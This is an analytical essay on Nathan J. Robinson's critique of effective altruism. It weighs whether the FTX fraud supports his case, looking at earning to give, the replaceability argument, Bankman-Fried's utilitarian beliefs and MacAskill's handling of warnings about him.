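# Nathan J. Robinson on effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

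## What Robinson wrote before FTX fell and what he added afterwards

Nathan J. Robinson is a political writer and the editor in chief of *Current Affairs*, a socialist magazine based in New Orleans. In September 2022 he published a long essay there attacking effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The essay criticized Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, by name. Two months later Bankman-Fried lost his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and nearly all of his fortune, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Whether the collapse supports Robinson's criticism depends on what he wrote before it and what he added afterwards.

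### The movement

Effective altruism (EA) starts from an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in the early 1970s. Someone walking home in a new suit sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would wade in, even though it would ruin the suit. Singer held that it should make no difference if the child is on another continent, so people in rich countries who accept a duty to rescue the child in the pond ought also to give away a good part of their spare income. In the 2000s philosophers at Oxford, William MacAskill and Toby Ord among them, asked where that money should go, and calculated that anti-malarial bed nets and deworming were better choices than, say, disaster relief. Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and fierce critic of the movement, tells this history quite fairly in a conversation with Robinson published in Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism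 and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). Much of the movement's style comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, though Torres allows that an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian.

Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. If the aim is to pay for as many bed nets as possible, a banker may do more than an aid worker. MacAskill recommended finance on these grounds and claimed that people who did this could each save hundreds of lives. Malik (2023) writes in *Ineffective Altruism* that MacAskill says he lives on £26,000 a year and gives away the rest. Bankman-Fried was an early recruit. The philosopher Crary (2023) writes in *Radical Philosophy* that in 2012 MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went to the trading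 firm Jane Street Capital and later into crypto.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists extend Singer's argument from distance to time. If how far away a child lives does not matter morally, when she is born may not matter either. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so on this reasoning, reducing an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential) can do more good than relieving poverty today. MacAskill's book defending the view, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in the summer of 2022 and received wide and often friendly coverage. Robinson's essay followed within weeks.

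### "Defective Altruism"

Robinson's *Defective Altruism* (2022) is openly a polemic, but he begins with a concession. When he first met the movement, around 2013, the pitch sounded "rather compelling" to him, and he thought it sensible of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to check which charities really save lives. He was put off by the next step, from making sure that a charity works to demanding that everyone do the most good they possibly can. He recalls a graduate student telling a law student not to become a public defender, because she would save more lives as a corporate lawyer who gave her salary to a malaria charity.

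Robinson also objects to the utilitarian core of effective altruism, using an argument from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Effective altruists can either drop the demand to maximise, which leaves little beyond the platitude that we should help others, or keep it and accept whatever horrible act follows from their calculations. Robinson thinks many of them keep it and avoid mentioning the consequences. As examples, he cites MacAskill's defence of buying sweatshop goods and an article MacAskill co-wrote on the moral benefits of killing Cecil the lion. He also cites a talk at an EA event called "Invest in Evil to Do More Good?", in which a lecturer suggested that a foundation fighting climate change might hold fossil fuel shares, since they would pay best when emissions were highest and the foundation most needed money.

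That last idea is ordinary hedging. Robinson quotes it at length without answering it, trusting the reader to find the conclusion monstrous. This is good satire, but an effective altruist can reply that a strange conclusion isn't necessarily false. Robinson raised this point himself in his 2023 conversation with Torres, asking which of the premises a critic should reject.

Robinson also criticises the movement for neglecting politics. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* ends with four things for the reader to do: give regularly, write down a plan for bringing EA into one's life, sign up to the mailing list and tell other people. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* has a seven-step plan whose only political action is to send one's representatives a message about foreign aid. Robinson finds nothing in the movement's main manifestos about organising campaigns such as Fight for 15, the American push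 for a higher minimum wage. He argues that if the aim is to get money from Wall Street to people who need it more, a tax will do that far better than waiting for individual bankers to be generous for thirty years.

The philosopher Brian Berkey had replied to this objection that if collective politics does more good than charity, EA's own principles recommend collective politics, and the critic is just an effective altruist with different estimates. Robinson accepts the point. He writes that one could be a socialist effective altruist, and he believes the socialist conclusion himself. But he separates the wish to help others well, which he shares, from "the actually-existing Effective Altruism movement" of particular intellectuals, organisations and discussion groups, who in his view have no serious interest in social movements. By 2023 he had summarised his position as "I am a socialist because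 I am a lowercase effective altruist."

The distinction is fair, and it matters for the FTX question because much of Robinson's case is about what a specific group of people recommend, fund and admire. The career of their most famous donor is evidence about that, whether or not it is also evidence about moral philosophy.

Robinson finds the movement's priorities bizarre. 80,000 Hours, the EA organisation that gives career advice, listed four top problems at the time: artificial intelligence, research into what the priorities should be, building effective altruism, and pandemics. Nuclear security and extreme climate change ranked lower. Robinson calls building effective altruism a "moral pyramid scheme", since each recruit does good by recruiting others. He credits 80,000 Hours with warning about pandemics long before COVID-19, but complains that its staff worry mainly about a pandemic that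 would kill everyone, and so give little thought to whether poor people get the same care as rich ones. Human extinction in itself does not trouble him much ("Let the manatees have the planet, I say!"). He dismisses the concern about AI as science fiction.

Robinson closes by presenting socialism as his alternative. He writes that doing good takes dedication and a willingness to do dull work alongside other people, and that socialists have been doing this for a very long time. He commends their movement because it rests on no repugnant arguments and includes people capitalism has harmed. He does not compare what socialists and effective altruists have achieved for a given amount of effort, which is the first comparison an effective altruist would ask for.

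### The passage on Bankman-Fried

Robinson's original passage on Bankman-Fried is two sentences long and presents him as one of several people making or following the argument for earning to give. Robinson notes that 80,000 Hours had favourably profiled a man who, "inspired by these arguments", founded one of the leading crypto exchanges, and adds in brackets, "in other words, started a business helping people commit fraud". He puts Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion and describes him as a political mega-donor who had given to Joe Biden, Joe Manchin and the Democratic National Committee, was trying to get effective altruists elected, and supported pro-crypto policies.

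In the bracketed gloss, which now looks prophetic, Robinson calls FTX a business that helps *people* commit fraud. This reads most naturally as a jibe at the whole crypto trade, on the grounds that plenty of coins are scams and whoever runs the exchange where the public buys them is helping the scammers. He gives no sign of suspecting that Bankman-Fried was taking his own customers' money, and hardly anyone outside the firm suspected it. The financial reporter Zeke Faux, already sceptical of crypto, spent a couple of days at FTX's offices in early 2022 and still took the exchange for an honest business, as he told Robinson in Current Affairs' *The Rise and Fall of Crypto Lunacy* (2023).

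In a harsher footnote, Robinson imagines a billionaire who will donate enough to save 1,000 lives if he may set a homeless man on fire. Robinson writes that no moral person could accept the deal, and he admits he has never heard an effective altruist defend it. But funding good works from a harmful trade seems to him not much different, and he writes that an effective altruist who gets rich on "planet-destroying cryptocurrency is just setting more people on fire". The victims he has in mind are people harmed by crypto's environmental damage, not depositors.

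In the same footnote, Robinson writes that it is "very easy to imagine an Effective Altruist supervillain". This is about as close as the essay comes to a prediction, and the villain he had once invented for a story was a virus researcher who means to kill most of humanity for the greater good. In another note he quotes Torres as saying that the longtermist community welcomed people who had "generated fortunes off Ponzi schemes", though Torres names nobody in the quoted passage.

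### The collapse

FTX looked to customers like a stockbroker's app. You sent in $1,000, bought some Dogecoin, and saw the Dogecoin on your screen. But as Faux explained to Robinson, the exchange had lent the money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, which gambled with it. Witnesses at the trial testified that FTX also lost hundreds of millions of dollars on MobileCoin and secretly shifted the loss to Alameda, which could cover it with borrowed customer money. Investors and customers might have left if they had known. When customers panicked in November 2022 and asked for their money back, about $8 billion was missing. FTX declared bankruptcy in the middle of that month.

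In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He appealed, and on 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court ruled against him. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the judges called the evidence of his role "robust" and found that it did not matter whether he could have repaid customers in full, as he claimed. They also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion. The same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

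### The note added after the crash

After the crash, Robinson inserted an undated update in square brackets right after his two sentences on Bankman-Fried. It mentions a reported loss of 94% of Bankman-Fried's net worth in a single day and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice, but not the bankruptcy or any criminal charge, so he probably wrote it within days of the crash.

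Robinson treats the crash there as a story about crypto. He writes that a "spectacular sudden collapse" is "not uncommon in crypto", which is one reason he advises readers to stay well away from it. His only comment on effective altruism is that the collapse "may well prove a major blow" to the movement's future funding. He does not connect the movement's philosophy to the crash, mention utilitarianism or earning to give, or remind readers that he had used the word "fraud" a few lines earlier.

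The note is restrained for a writer who had just called the movement's intellectual core poisoned beyond saving. Timing may explain some of this, since in the first days an outsider could not easily tell a theft from a bad bet. But anyone who reads *Defective Altruism* today finds the jibe about fraud almost side by side with the news of the crash, which makes the jibe seem more like a prediction than it was.

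### The later interviews

The first of the two later texts is Robinson's conversation with Torres, whose transcript Current Affairs published on 7 May 2023, half a year after the bankruptcy. Only Torres brings up FTX. Torres names Bankman-Fried as someone who went to Jane Street to earn to give, and says that the movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding before the "catastrophic collapse" and still had billions after it. Robinson does not take up the subject of FTX. He answers that he and Torres spend so much time on these ideas because they "threaten to have some success", which suggests he did not think the scandal had finished the movement.

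One remark there could easily have made a listener in 2023 think of Bankman-Fried, though Robinson did not name him. He said that longtermism "gives you cover to do destructive things" for the sake of an enormous future good. This was a general warning about the doctrine, made in a discussion of simulated people and utopian futures, and quoting it as his verdict on FTX would misrepresent him.

Robinson finally discusses Bankman-Fried directly in his interview with Faux, which Current Affairs published in November 2023. They spoke during the trial, and the transcript mentions the conviction only in a bracketed insertion. Robinson says that Bankman-Fried "did not, in fact, mean well". Faux disagrees, and thinks Bankman-Fried was dangerous because he sincerely believed in saving the world. Robinson presses him on this and on Bankman-Fried's habit of justifying his choices by expected value,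 the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. Robinson doesn't mention his own essay in the interview, and he doesn't claim there, in the Torres conversation or in the bracketed update that events had vindicated it.

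## Does the fraud support his case against earning to give?

Anyone who wants to argue that the fraud proved Robinson right has to build the case for him, partly from his essay and partly from other people's work. A reasonable version goes like this:

1. Effective altruists urged talented young people to get rich in order to give the money away. Robinson says this outright, and nobody disputes it.
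2. The reasoning behind that advice weakens ordinary moral limits, because enough good done elsewhere can make up for a harm. Robinson says this too, and much of his essay is about it.
3. Bankman-Fried followed the reasoning. Robinson says half of this. He repeats the story that the case for earning to give inspired Bankman-Fried to start an exchange, but not that it loosened his scruples.
4. The fraud resulted. This is reconstruction, and it comes from other critics.

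Dorf (2022), in *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried*, asked whether Bankman-Fried's arrest discredits effective altruism and whether it should. The arrest obviously hurt the movement's reputation. Whether it should count against the movement's ideas depends on whether those ideas contributed to the fraud.

### The replaceability argument

Robinson's best evidence that the reasoning weakens moral limits is the replaceability argument, the claim that taking a harmful job adds little harm because someone else would have taken it anyway. MacAskill (2013) explains the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* with the example of Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away $100,000.

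Suppose that as a doctor she would save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, somebody almost as good would take it and save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give little away, so charities would not otherwise get most of the money she donated. Her $100,000 would pay for two doctors, and she could give it to a better charity than the one that offered her a job. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good she would have done in person would happen without her. By his estimate, giving is therefore 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times better than doing the charity work herself.

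The same subtraction applies to harm. MacAskill's example is an engineer at a petrochemical company. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that she does ten units of harm a year through the company's emissions, and that the person who would otherwise hold the job would also do ten. By taking the job she adds 10 − 10 = 0 units of harm. If she is a little more careful and does nine, she reduces the harm by one unit, and her donations do further good. MacAskill concludes that it would be "perverse" to call a much less lucrative but blameless career ethically preferable.

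Robinson objects that the argument for the engineer works equally well for a concentration camp guard. He made this point in *Defective Altruism* and again, after FTX, in the Current Affairs conversation with Torres: if every decent person refuses to be a guard, only sadists will do it, so a decent person ought to apply.

MacAskill had anticipated this problem. He separates "morally controversial" careers, such as oil, arms and some kinds of finance, from "reprehensible" ones, such as hit man, drug dealer, child trafficker and camp guard, and he defends only the controversial kind. Robinson told Torres that MacAskill had "wriggled out" of the problem by announcing that some things are too immoral for anyone to do. That is a bit unfair, because MacAskill gives reasons. He argues that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring himself to do a reprehensible job, and that doing it would put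 others off earning to give. He also says such jobs face moral objections that don't depend on adding up consequences. MacAskill thinks those objections lose their force when nobody ends up worse off than they would have been, or when the harm is an unintended side effect of a much larger good.

But a guard who is kinder than average leaves no prisoner worse off than the sadist would have. MacAskill himself cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler's case shows that a good person can work inside an evil system, but it also makes it harder to say why the guard's job is ruled out in principle. MacAskill can add a separate rule against taking part in atrocities, as most people would, but Robinson is largely right that he can't derive it from the replaceability argument.

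Robinson was also late, because 80,000 Hours had already told readers in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) not to excuse a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. It argued that nobody knows how much of the harm would have happened anyway, that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm", and that if a hitman is about to shoot somebody, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment earlier. The organisation apologised for having presented replaceability too simply in its early days, when it sometimes used the idea as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It continued to recommend earning to give on other grounds, mainly that money is flexible and that some people are unusually good at making it. Robinson noticed that the movement was saying less about bankers, but he attributed this to "optics" and didn't mention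 the apology.

### Who would have replaced Bankman-Fried?

When Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, the replaceability argument fitted him well, because somebody else would have taken the job and would probably have kept the money. But a founder isn't filling a vacancy. If FTX had never existed, some of its customers would no doubt have lost money gambling on a rival exchange, so perhaps he could have discounted the harm of encouraging people to gamble, but not the theft, because there is no reason to think someone else in his place would have taken the customers' money. On MacAskill's own method, practically all of that loss counts against Bankman-Fried.

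So the collapse adds very little support to the camp guard objection, which was already a good one. It does expose a different weakness in the advice to earn to give. MacAskill had listed entrepreneurship among the "morally innocuous" careers. When he considered the danger of corruption, he worried that a high earner would adopt his colleagues' values and keep the money. His remedy was to announce one's plans widely, so that backing out would be embarrassing.

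Bankman-Fried had announced his plans very publicly. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen introduced him as perhaps "the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away". A public promise may keep a donor from quietly dropping his plan to give, but it doesn't prevent him from stealing in order to go on giving, and it may make him more reluctant to admit a loss. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours (2023) rewrote its advice on earning to give, adding Bankman-Fried as a negative example and discussing the risks of harm and corruption at greater length.

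### Did he believe it?

The argument that the fraud vindicates Robinson works only if Bankman-Fried took the philosophy seriously, which Robinson doubted. In the Current Affairs interview with Zeke Faux, he complained that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine was still calling Bankman-Fried "well-intentioned" in November 2022.

Faux said he was probably closer to Levine. As soon as FTX failed, he had been sure that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, but he thought the wish to save the world was sincere, and dangerous for that reason. He imagined Bankman-Fried and his colleagues reasoning that if they admitted the exchange's loss, it might fail, but if they covered the loss with customer money, they might become trillionaires, pay for research into safe AI and one day prevent a catastrophe. Robinson asked whether he meant megalomania, and Faux said yes. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had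 testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. But Faux said that nothing at the trial had suggested these people didn't believe in effective altruism.

Robinson then brought up messages that Bankman-Fried had exchanged with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper shortly after the collapse. Piper had asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", and he had answered "yeah", adding that this wasn't all of it but was a lot. Robinson took him to mean that he believed none of it. Faux thought he was disowning only business ethics and his professed respect for regulators. On this view, Bankman-Fried really was a hardcore utilitarian who had been pretending to have more normal morals.

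The philosopher Eden Lin had defended much the same reading in November 2022, in the comments under *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried that he had said in an earlier conversation that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and he had replied that this was "not true, not really". Lin inferred that what he called a front was probably his respect for ordinary moral rules. Another commenter, Joseph Rachiele, objected that Bankman-Fried had also said in the earlier conversation that there must be a line somewhere, and that he never took this back.

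A few text messages can't settle the matter, but Lin's reading fits better with what Bankman-Fried had said for a decade. In 2012, long before he had investors to impress, he described himself on his blog as a strict utilitarian, one who judges each act by the total happiness it produces. Faux also told Robinson that he had asked Bankman-Fried in an early conversation why he didn't just steal $5 billion from crypto people and spend it on mosquito nets. Bankman-Fried answered that charities don't want dirty money and that he could make more by running an honest business. Both are reasons to think theft would raise less money for charity, and someone with no better reason not to steal will stay honest only as long as he believes that.

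Robinson and Faux describe Bankman-Fried differently, and a critic of effective altruism has to choose between their accounts. If he was using the movement as cover, then it was too trusting of a rich man, as universities and churches have often been. That complaint is fair and suits Robinson's dislike of billionaire philanthropy. But it doesn't support the claim that utilitarian reasoning leads to fraud, because on this account Bankman-Fried didn't believe in it. If his belief was sincere, the philosophy may well have been a motive for the crime, and Robinson's remark about him not meaning well is mostly wrong. Bankman-Fried may also have believed in the cause while enjoying being important, in which case both criticisms apply in a weaker form.

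Robinson did not need to take this position. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that "good intentions count for very little" and gave Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam as an example of the harm a well-meaning man can do. That essay fits Faux's portrayal of Bankman-Fried much better than it fits Robinson's own.

### The 51/49 gamble

Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk also supports Faux's reading. Most people get much less out of their second billion dollars than their first. This is far less true of a donor buying mosquito nets, so he has less reason to play safe. In an interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to Bankman-Fried that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most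 "and maybe least successful" people.

Cowen took this further by asking Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said yes, provided that the second Earth was far enough away to be a real addition. Robinson remembered the odds as 50/50 when he raised the gamble with Faux, who corrected him. The difference matters. If the value of the world is 1, a single play at even odds has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as not playing. At 51/49 it is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. Every play multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value will never stop.

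After ten plays the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, a 22% gain. But the world survives only if all ten plays succeed, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12%, or one in 840. If they do, the world is worth 1,024 times what it was. The expected value rises only because of this one very large and very unlikely gain.

Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether this wasn't just the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a coin game whose average payout is infinite although nearly everyone who plays it wins very little. He also asked whether Bankman-Fried would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence". The philosopher Avram Hiller, also commenting on the Daily Nous post, thought that Bankman-Fried had in effect been playing this game with FTX, and that bankruptcy was inevitable given enough time. Faux similarly told Robinson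 that if you keep flipping a coin, it eventually lands on tails.

Still, a donor can bet his whole fortune and lose it without committing a crime. To do what was done at FTX, he has to bet other people's deposits and lie to them about it, which also requires him to think that his customers' right to their money is just one more consideration to weigh. A strict utilitarian who judges every act separately can think this, but so do many people who have never read any philosophy.

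### Hoel's case that the philosophy led to the fraud

Erik Hoel, whose work Robinson had relied on in 2022, had argued before the collapse that the movement's utilitarian core was a poison, for instance on EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). Within days of the collapse, he argued in *FTX*, an essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that the crash was the result of "the moral philosophy of EA brought to its logical conclusion", an argument Robinson never made. Hoel accepted that hardly anyone in effective altruism outside the company had known what was going on.

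Hoel had decent evidence. Nishad Singh, a member of Bankman-Fried's inner circle, had said of the company that "everything was EA to start with". Wiblin's remarks showed that others shared Bankman-Fried's taste for huge altruistic bets. Some defenders suggested that Bankman-Fried had overlooked rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules do the most good overall instead of judging each act separately. But Hoel had found a blog post in which Bankman-Fried rejected that view. Bankman-Fried argued that you can write in an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, and that after enough exceptions you are judging each act separately again.

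But Hoel was writing before the trial. He likened FTX to a bank that had kept too little in reserve, allowed that "maybe more shady things happened", and supposed that with better luck it might have survived and its founder might have given away a trillion dollars. The evidence that FTX had been secretly moving its losses to Alameda makes this account look generous. Someone who blames the philosophy has to explain the lying as well as the gambling, and Faux's imagined cover-up does this better than Hoel's essay. Hoel also blames "hubris borrowed from Wall Street and risk borrowed from crypto", which makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse he can attribute to the philosophy, especially since plenty of effective altruists shared Bankman-Fried's premises and didn't steal from anybody.

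### The replies

Effective altruists can fairly answer that they had told people not to do this. Besides MacAskill's limits and the 2015 apology, 80,000 Hours had broadcast an interview with the researcher Stefan Schubert on why it is a bad idea to break rules even for a good cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* discusses the question at the greatest length, and uses a banker committing fraud as an example of harm that good works do not excuse. The organisation argues that such harm may violate people's rights and ruin a whole movement's reputation. It adds that people tend to overestimate the good they will do, so they should be especially careful when they stand to keep money or status for themselves.

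However, 80,000 Hours expanded this article after FTX fell, so not all of it can be treated as a warning that Bankman-Fried ignored. The organisation has the rough impression from the philosophical literature that many people would allow a harm once the benefits are 100 times larger. It cautions that this assumes we can be certain about the size of both. This still leaves a loophole, because a donor who thinks his money may save the entire future of humanity will easily conclude that the benefits are more than 100 times larger than the harm.

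Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, offers a more philosophical defence. Effective altruism doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian or to give up moral constraints, and the case for earning to give covers only permissible careers, which excludes working as a hit man and, presumably, embezzling. This defends the principle well, but Robinson was complaining about how actual effective altruists behave, which Chappell sets aside as a sociological question of limited philosophical interest.

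The Daily Nous post questions why anyone would judge a moral theory by the people who fail to live up to it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, whom the post quotes, thinks this lets utilitarians off too easily, because whenever their ideas end in disaster, they conclude that someone applied them badly and never ask whether something in the theory invites bad applications. That's a good question, but it applies to other beliefs too. The post points out that people have gone on crusades because they thought God had sent them, and few believers take this as a reason to give up God.

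Crypto fraud could also happen without a philosophy behind it. Faux told Robinson about Alex Mashinsky, whose company Celsius took in cryptocurrency deposits, paid up to 18% interest on them and lent them out at much lower rates. Mashinsky told Faux that Celsius held $20 billion. It failed in the same year as FTX, and prosecutors charged Mashinsky with fraud. Faux's account of him doesn't mention utilitarianism. With so much customer money and so little supervision, greed and panic seem enough to explain a fraud, and effective altruism may at most have made one somewhat more likely.

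We can't judge from one company how much more likely earning to give makes fraud. That would require comparing how often people who earn to give commit fraud with how often other people in similar jobs do, and neither Robinson nor Hoel does this. FTX is slightly better evidence than a single wrongdoer would be, since several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues shared his beliefs and went along with him. But they worked for him, and some were his friends, so they hardly count as independent cases.

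The most useful support for the critics comes from 80,000 Hours. In 2023 its staff wrote that Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace "naive maximising" had plausibly contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. They called that willingness "unusual", which keeps most of the blame on him, and they still defended earning to give with the right safeguards. But they also toned down the language of maximising across the site. They now write about doing more good, or about doing good as one important goal among several, instead of doing the most good, the demand that had first put Robinson off.

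## His claims about MacAskill, the movement's leaders and their donors

In *Defective Altruism*, published in September 2022, before FTX collapsed, Robinson wrote that MacAskill and Singer are naive about politics, and that effective altruism guards its brand and plays down its stranger beliefs, gets its money from a few billionaires, and neglects taxation and mass movements. In a conversation with Torres that Current Affairs published in May 2023, he repeated the charge about taxation and mass movements at length and the one about strange beliefs more briefly. He didn't bring up billionaire donors. Torres made the remark about an estate in Oxfordshire, though Robinson did speak of "elites based out of a castle in Oxford".

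### Politics and taxes

In the essay Robinson called the two philosophers "at best incredibly naive about politics and social action", and at worst unwilling to consider radical change. Some of his evidence was odd, such as an EA voting guide to the Democratic presidential primary that somebody showed him in 2019. The guide contained a lot of arithmetic and recommended Cory Booker, partly because Booker favoured charter schools. Robinson admitted that Singer had once been a candidate for the Australian Greens and that Bankman-Fried had "certainly gotten political".

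He told Torres that effective altruists neglect mass movements because they start with an individual who wants to know what difference she makes, and nobody can measure what one person adds to a political movement. In a footnote to the essay, he had also quoted advice from 80,000 Hours that when lots of people already work on an issue, the best opportunities are gone. Anyone who follows that advice will tend to avoid causes that already have many supporters.

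Berkey's reply that EA's own principles leave room for political campaigns still holds. Measurement is no real obstacle, because effective altruists already spend money on things nobody can measure, such as lowering the risk of human extinction. They estimate the expected value instead, and they could do the same for a tax campaign. If they don't, the reason is their habits, not their principles, which is roughly what Robinson said. He told Torres that he had read denials that EA neglects politics and didn't find them credible, but he gave no figures for what EA donors spend on it.

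Robinson's own remedy is a tax on Wall Street, but the money would go to a government, and the governments of rich countries spend little of their revenue on the world's poorest people. A banker who earns to give can at least choose to fund work against malaria. Robinson's remedy depends on the campaign for the tax winning and the legislature spending the money well, and he doesn't estimate the odds of either.

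FTX has little bearing on this argument, except that it showed how some of the movement's political ambitions had been funded. TIME's 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, reported that prosecutors alleged Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for political donations in other people's names.

### The brand

MacAskill had worried aloud about "damaging my brand, or the brand of effective altruism". Robinson repeats a New Yorker story that MacAskill once made a moral case for closing the gap between his front teeth, arguing that people with nice teeth are more persuasive. Robinson also cites a reviewer from inside the movement who feared that newcomers would feel "bait-and-switched" when they found out how much effective altruists care about AI.

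MacAskill himself supplied better evidence after the collapse. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), he told the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, that Bankman-Fried had wanted to call all his philanthropy the FTX Foundation. MacAskill thought it was a bad move to tie a charity to a crypto company, and his prudent objection led to the Future Fund, a branch of the foundation with its own name.

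MacAskill was less careful about Bankman-Fried's image. He had publicly praised Bankman-Fried for being a vegan who drove a Corolla, although he had visited the very expensive complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine other people. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, a post on the movement's main online forum, MacAskill (2024) writes that he believed what he said. He had asked why they lived in such luxury, and a colleague told him that the company needed attractive, secure housing for its staff. A tenth of the penthouse was also only about 0.01% of Bankman-Fried's wealth. MacAskill's explanation is plausible, but it means he repeated a flattering story after accepting a fairly thin answer.

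Under the same post, a commenter with 20 years' experience in a multinational advised effective altruists to put Bankman-Fried "on one side, and EA on the other side" and to be careful about soul-searching in public. Another replied that the more the movement proclaims its innocence without evidence, the guiltier it looks. The first comment fits Robinson's account of the movement much better than the second.

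### MacAskill's dealings with Bankman-Fried

MacAskill told Greenberg that he met Bankman-Fried in 2012 (TIME puts it in 2013), over lunch before MacAskill's talk in Boston. Somebody had put them in touch because Bankman-Fried was active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. Bankman-Fried was considering earning to give, politics and journalism. MacAskill was most struck that Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, had brought him up as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. When they met again six months later at a vegan conference, Bankman-Fried already had an internship at Jane Street.

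MacAskill gave Bankman-Fried a career plan, but Bankman-Fried had already learned the moral theory at home. MacAskill now writes that he is "horrified" to have introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement.

The movement also helped build the business. Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME reports that the first money came from two EA donors: Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said that almost everyone who joined early on was an effective altruist.

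In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the rest of the management team asked Bankman-Fried to sell his stake and leave. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the managers and roughly half of the 30 employees resigned.

Four years later, on 29 March 2022, MacAskill texted Elon Musk to suggest that Bankman-Fried join him in buying Twitter. He wrote that Bankman-Fried could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, and perhaps $15 billion with outside financing. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" A lawsuit made the messages public at the end of September 2022, the month of Robinson's essay. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) reported that a senior banker at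 Morgan Stanley had also vouched for Bankman-Fried, calling him an "ultra genius". MacAskill's mistake is hardly proof of corruption if a senior banker misjudged Bankman-Fried too. But no one has reported that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues complained about him to the banker, as they had to MacAskill.

### What the leaders had heard

Four people told TIME that in 2018 Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead (who later ran the Future Fund) and Holden Karnofsky (who went on to co-lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy). At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In an email TIME reviewed, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported some of this the week after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

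Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill told Greenberg that the conversation was heated, that he remembered it being about something else, and that the person concerned doesn't think he meant to intimidate anyone.

MacAskill's defence, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, is that the people who left Alameda had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing conflict and always wanting to double down, but had also expected the company to fail. When Alameda and FTX instead made billions and leading investors put money in, he thought that these critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of them apparently thought so too. Former critics advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or kept their savings on FTX. One later wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat". Several people who had left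 in 2018 or cut their investment checked MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

This explains fairly well why he didn't suspect fraud, but it is a poor reason to vouch for someone's character. The critics had been wrong to think the business would fail, but its success couldn't show that its founder was honest. One commenter asked MacAskill why his summary of the complaints covered Bankman-Fried's competence but not his ethics, when TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay had specifically raised his honesty. Another pointed out that staying on good terms with FTX also meant staying close to its money, so the critics' change of mind was weak evidence.

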